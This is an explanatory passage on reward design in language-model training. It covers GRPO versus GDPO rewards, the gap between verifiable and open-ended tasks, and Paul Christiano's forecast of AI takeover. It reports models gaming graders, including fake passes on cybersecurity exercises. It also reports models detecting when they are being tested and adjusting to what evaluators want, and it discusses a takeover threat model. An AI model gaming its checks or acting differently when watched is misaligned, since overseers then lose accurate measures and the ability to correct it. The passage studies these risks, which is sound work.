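With the original length reward, both algorithms made the model less accurate than it was before training. Changing the condition for earning that reward improved accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO. Switching from GRPO to GDPO improved it by 2.9 points with the original reward and 4.4 with the changed one. The definition of the reward therefore mattered about as much as how the algorithm combined the separate rewards.

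A third experiment added a reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, this cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2 to 2.5 per cent on one set of programming problems, while the share of tests passed stayed at about 66 per cent. A program that does nothing also runs without errors, but the reward for passing tests discouraged this loophole.

GDPO's inventors ran all of these comparisons, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Other work has begun to use the method, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to search for information.

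### Where results are easy to check

If training depends on good rewards, language models should improve fastest at tasks where a program can check the result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe this pattern as a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents attempted open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

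METR found a similar difference in agents inside AI companies. If progress was easy to verify, the agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, according to METR's *june 2026 progress report* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that an update in November added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

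Data from everyday work is consistent with this. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for the length of task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time with estimates based on benchmarks. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

These findings fit the view that reward is the bottleneck but do not establish it, because open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and to depend on unwritten knowledge. Progress on them is harder to measure for the same reason that it is harder to reward, so some of it may go unnoticed. Cheating may also account for some of the apparent lead on checkable tasks. A program can perfectly check the answers to the cybersecurity exercises in Kouremetis's study, yet more than a third of the passes were not real solutions.

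Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, warned in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of a high risk that AI systems will take over from humans within three years. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Part of the argument is that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of teaching them to help people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as Field (2026) reports in *Sock puppets*. Christiano added that models can notice when someone is testing them and adjust to what the evaluator seems to want, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

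The evidence on cheating supports this account of training, but it does not by itself support the forecast, which also requires models that can defeat human efforts to stop them. In its June report, METR found that agents were weak at stealth and at anticipating opponents, both of which a takeover would presumably require. However, the report came out five months before the lectures, and Christiano's forecast is about future systems.

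Developers are trying to build better graders for open-ended work. These would give models more to learn from, but also more to exploit if the graders have flaws. According to the introduction to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known hacks to help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under human control.
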